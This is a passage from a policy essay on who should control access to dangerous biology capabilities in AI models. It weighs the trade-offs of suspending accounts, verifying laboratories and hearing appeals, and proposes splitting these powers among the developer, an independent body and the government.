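| Suspend first and give reasons later, or give reasons first | It stops an attack in progress | It prevents long shutdowns over minor findings |
| Require fixed documents, or fixed questions with varying evidence | Applicants know exactly what to send | Small and foreign laboratories can qualify |
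| Exempt the developer and the state, or apply the profiles to them | Safety testing and defence work go faster | No one holds the full configuration unobserved |

For a biosecurity laboratory, it is better to restrict a single capability and to judge projects, but both take more work. Restricting one capability requires a switch that can isolate it, and judging projects requires reviewers who understand virology. When someone may be using a stolen account to obtain a dangerous method, the developer or the government should be able to suspend access at once, and the law should then require whoever suspended it to justify the decision within days.

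The developer does not need to give up all four powers. It could keep turning capabilities on and off, because nobody else can do it as fast, and could draft the profiles for an outside panel of biologists to approve. An independent body could verify institutions and hear appeals. The government could check security records for the most dangerous categories and keep a power to suspend access that expires unless it publishes its reasons. This would cost more than letting Anthropic or OpenAI decide alone, and a small laboratory might have to deal with three organisations instead of one, but no single organisation could both refuse a laboratory and make the final decision on its appeal.
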